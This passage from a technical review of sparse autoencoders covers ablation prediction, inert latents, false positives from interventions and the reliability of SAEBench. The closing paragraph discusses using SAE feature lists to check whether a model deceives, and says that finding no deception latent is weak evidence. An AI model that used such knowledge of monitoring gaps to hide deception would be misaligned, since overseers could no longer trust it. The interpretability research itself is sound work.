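which is the average effect of the edit if it is small. They tested this on four pairs of a language model and an SAE. When they ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91 to 97% of the cases with any effect. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in only 17 to 35%. That is worse than tossing a coin, probably because the probe often predicts no change at all, for instance when the latent is inactive at the one position that the probe reads.

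In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the top latent in a statistical ranking hardly changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it only illustrates the problem.

A latent can also have the right direction but never activate when its feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, then checked whether the latent was ever active when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features failed this check. In a deliberately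 poor one, 17 failed, some with nearly perfect cosines.

The failures in the good SAE arise because two features that rarely occur together can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A latent with direction $\mathbf{d}$ then has a cosine of 1 with one feature and $-1$ with the other, so it counts as recovering both. But the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the latent is inactive whenever the second feature is present. Monitoring the latent would therefore miss the second feature, and ablating it would change nothing. Steering with it would still work, because subtracting $\mathbf{d}$ from the activations produces the second feature.

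Bal's figures come from an easy artificial case. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent. One of those was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often matching latents are inert.

Interventions have their own false positives. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, which a small example can illustrate. Let the activation have two coordinates. The first is $+1$ when a concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second controls the output and is always zero in normal use. Now take the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and copy the component along it from an activation with the concept, $(1,0)$, into one without it, $(-1,0)$. The component differs by $\sqrt2$, so the copying adds $(1,1)$ and gives

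$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

Editing activations along a direction can change the output by switching on a pathway that was dormant before, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the concept. Conversely, ablating a latent that the model does use may have no effect if a second route to the same answer takes over.

A more mundane error comes from the SAE itself. Replacing an activation $\mathbf{h}$ with an edited reconstruction also removes everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which may change the output by itself. The usual fix is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

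$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z})$$

Guo and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen all do this. The edited activation can still be one that the model would never produce.

For a claim about the model's own mechanism, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for a successful edit, pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, controls for reconstruction error, and checks on alternative pathways. For a circuit, researchers should also test the proposed connections between latents. These tests take much more work than ranking latents by a score, and researchers have to run them separately for each claim.

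### How far to trust the benchmarks

Most comparisons between SAEs rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of its measures. Two that are meant to show whether removing a few latents has a specific effect did badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most associated with one class, such as a profession, and measures whether the probe for that class degrades more than the others. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much removing the relevant latents reduces the bias.

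When 500 latents were removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. With 50 latents removed, Targeted Probe Perturbation averaged 0.094 on one SAE, but scores varied so much between random seeds that two SAEs would have to differ by more than 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. With five latents per probe, it could detect differences as small as 0.008. But even this measure had difficulty distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance variation. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best in each of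 the three rounds of training.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The auto-interpretability score is fairly repeatable, with differences above 0.016 likely to be real, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments it hardly distinguished trained networks from random ones. Chanin could not check the score against known features, because those features were artificial and had no meaning for a language model to describe.

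For image models, Chiaburu and colleagues checked an adapted auto-interpretability score with human volunteers and compared it with the standard measures of SAE quality. The standard measures did not correlate with this score or with one another, so an SAE could look interpretable by one measure and poor by another.

### Useful without being the model's own unit

Many people who work with SAEs would reply that they never needed the latents to be the true parts of the model. Paulo and Belrose themselves recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, and Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a latent can be useful for control even if the explanation of its mechanism is false.

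Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a system that removes latents associated with particular languages from text embeddings, so that a search finds documents with the right meaning in any language. Wu and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of SAEs, mention a study in which SAEs did very well at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of text-matching pattern, in its code. These practical successes don't depend on the model having a natural unit for the thing removed.

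The best argument for SAEs is that they can help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought to look for. A probe or a difference in means needs labelled examples of a concept already in mind, while an SAE gives researchers a long list of latents to look through. If a latent suggests that a model treats some group of texts oddly, the researchers can collect examples and test the suspicion by other means. The latent only has to be a good lead, so for this purpose it doesn't matter much whether another training run would have found it, or whether a random network would have produced readable latents too.

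Tests of usefulness still have to compare SAE features with the alternatives, because prompting or a simple probe often works better for a known concept. Song and colleagues add that instability is a practical problem, since descriptions people wrote for one SAE may not apply to the next.

The defence also doesn't cover every hope people have had for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope of listing all of a model's features, which might let someone verify that the model will never lie. The list would have to be complete, not just made up of useful latents, and a single SAE misses many readable latents that other runs find. Failing to find a latent for deception would therefore be poor evidence that the model does not deceive, although finding one could be a valuable lead.
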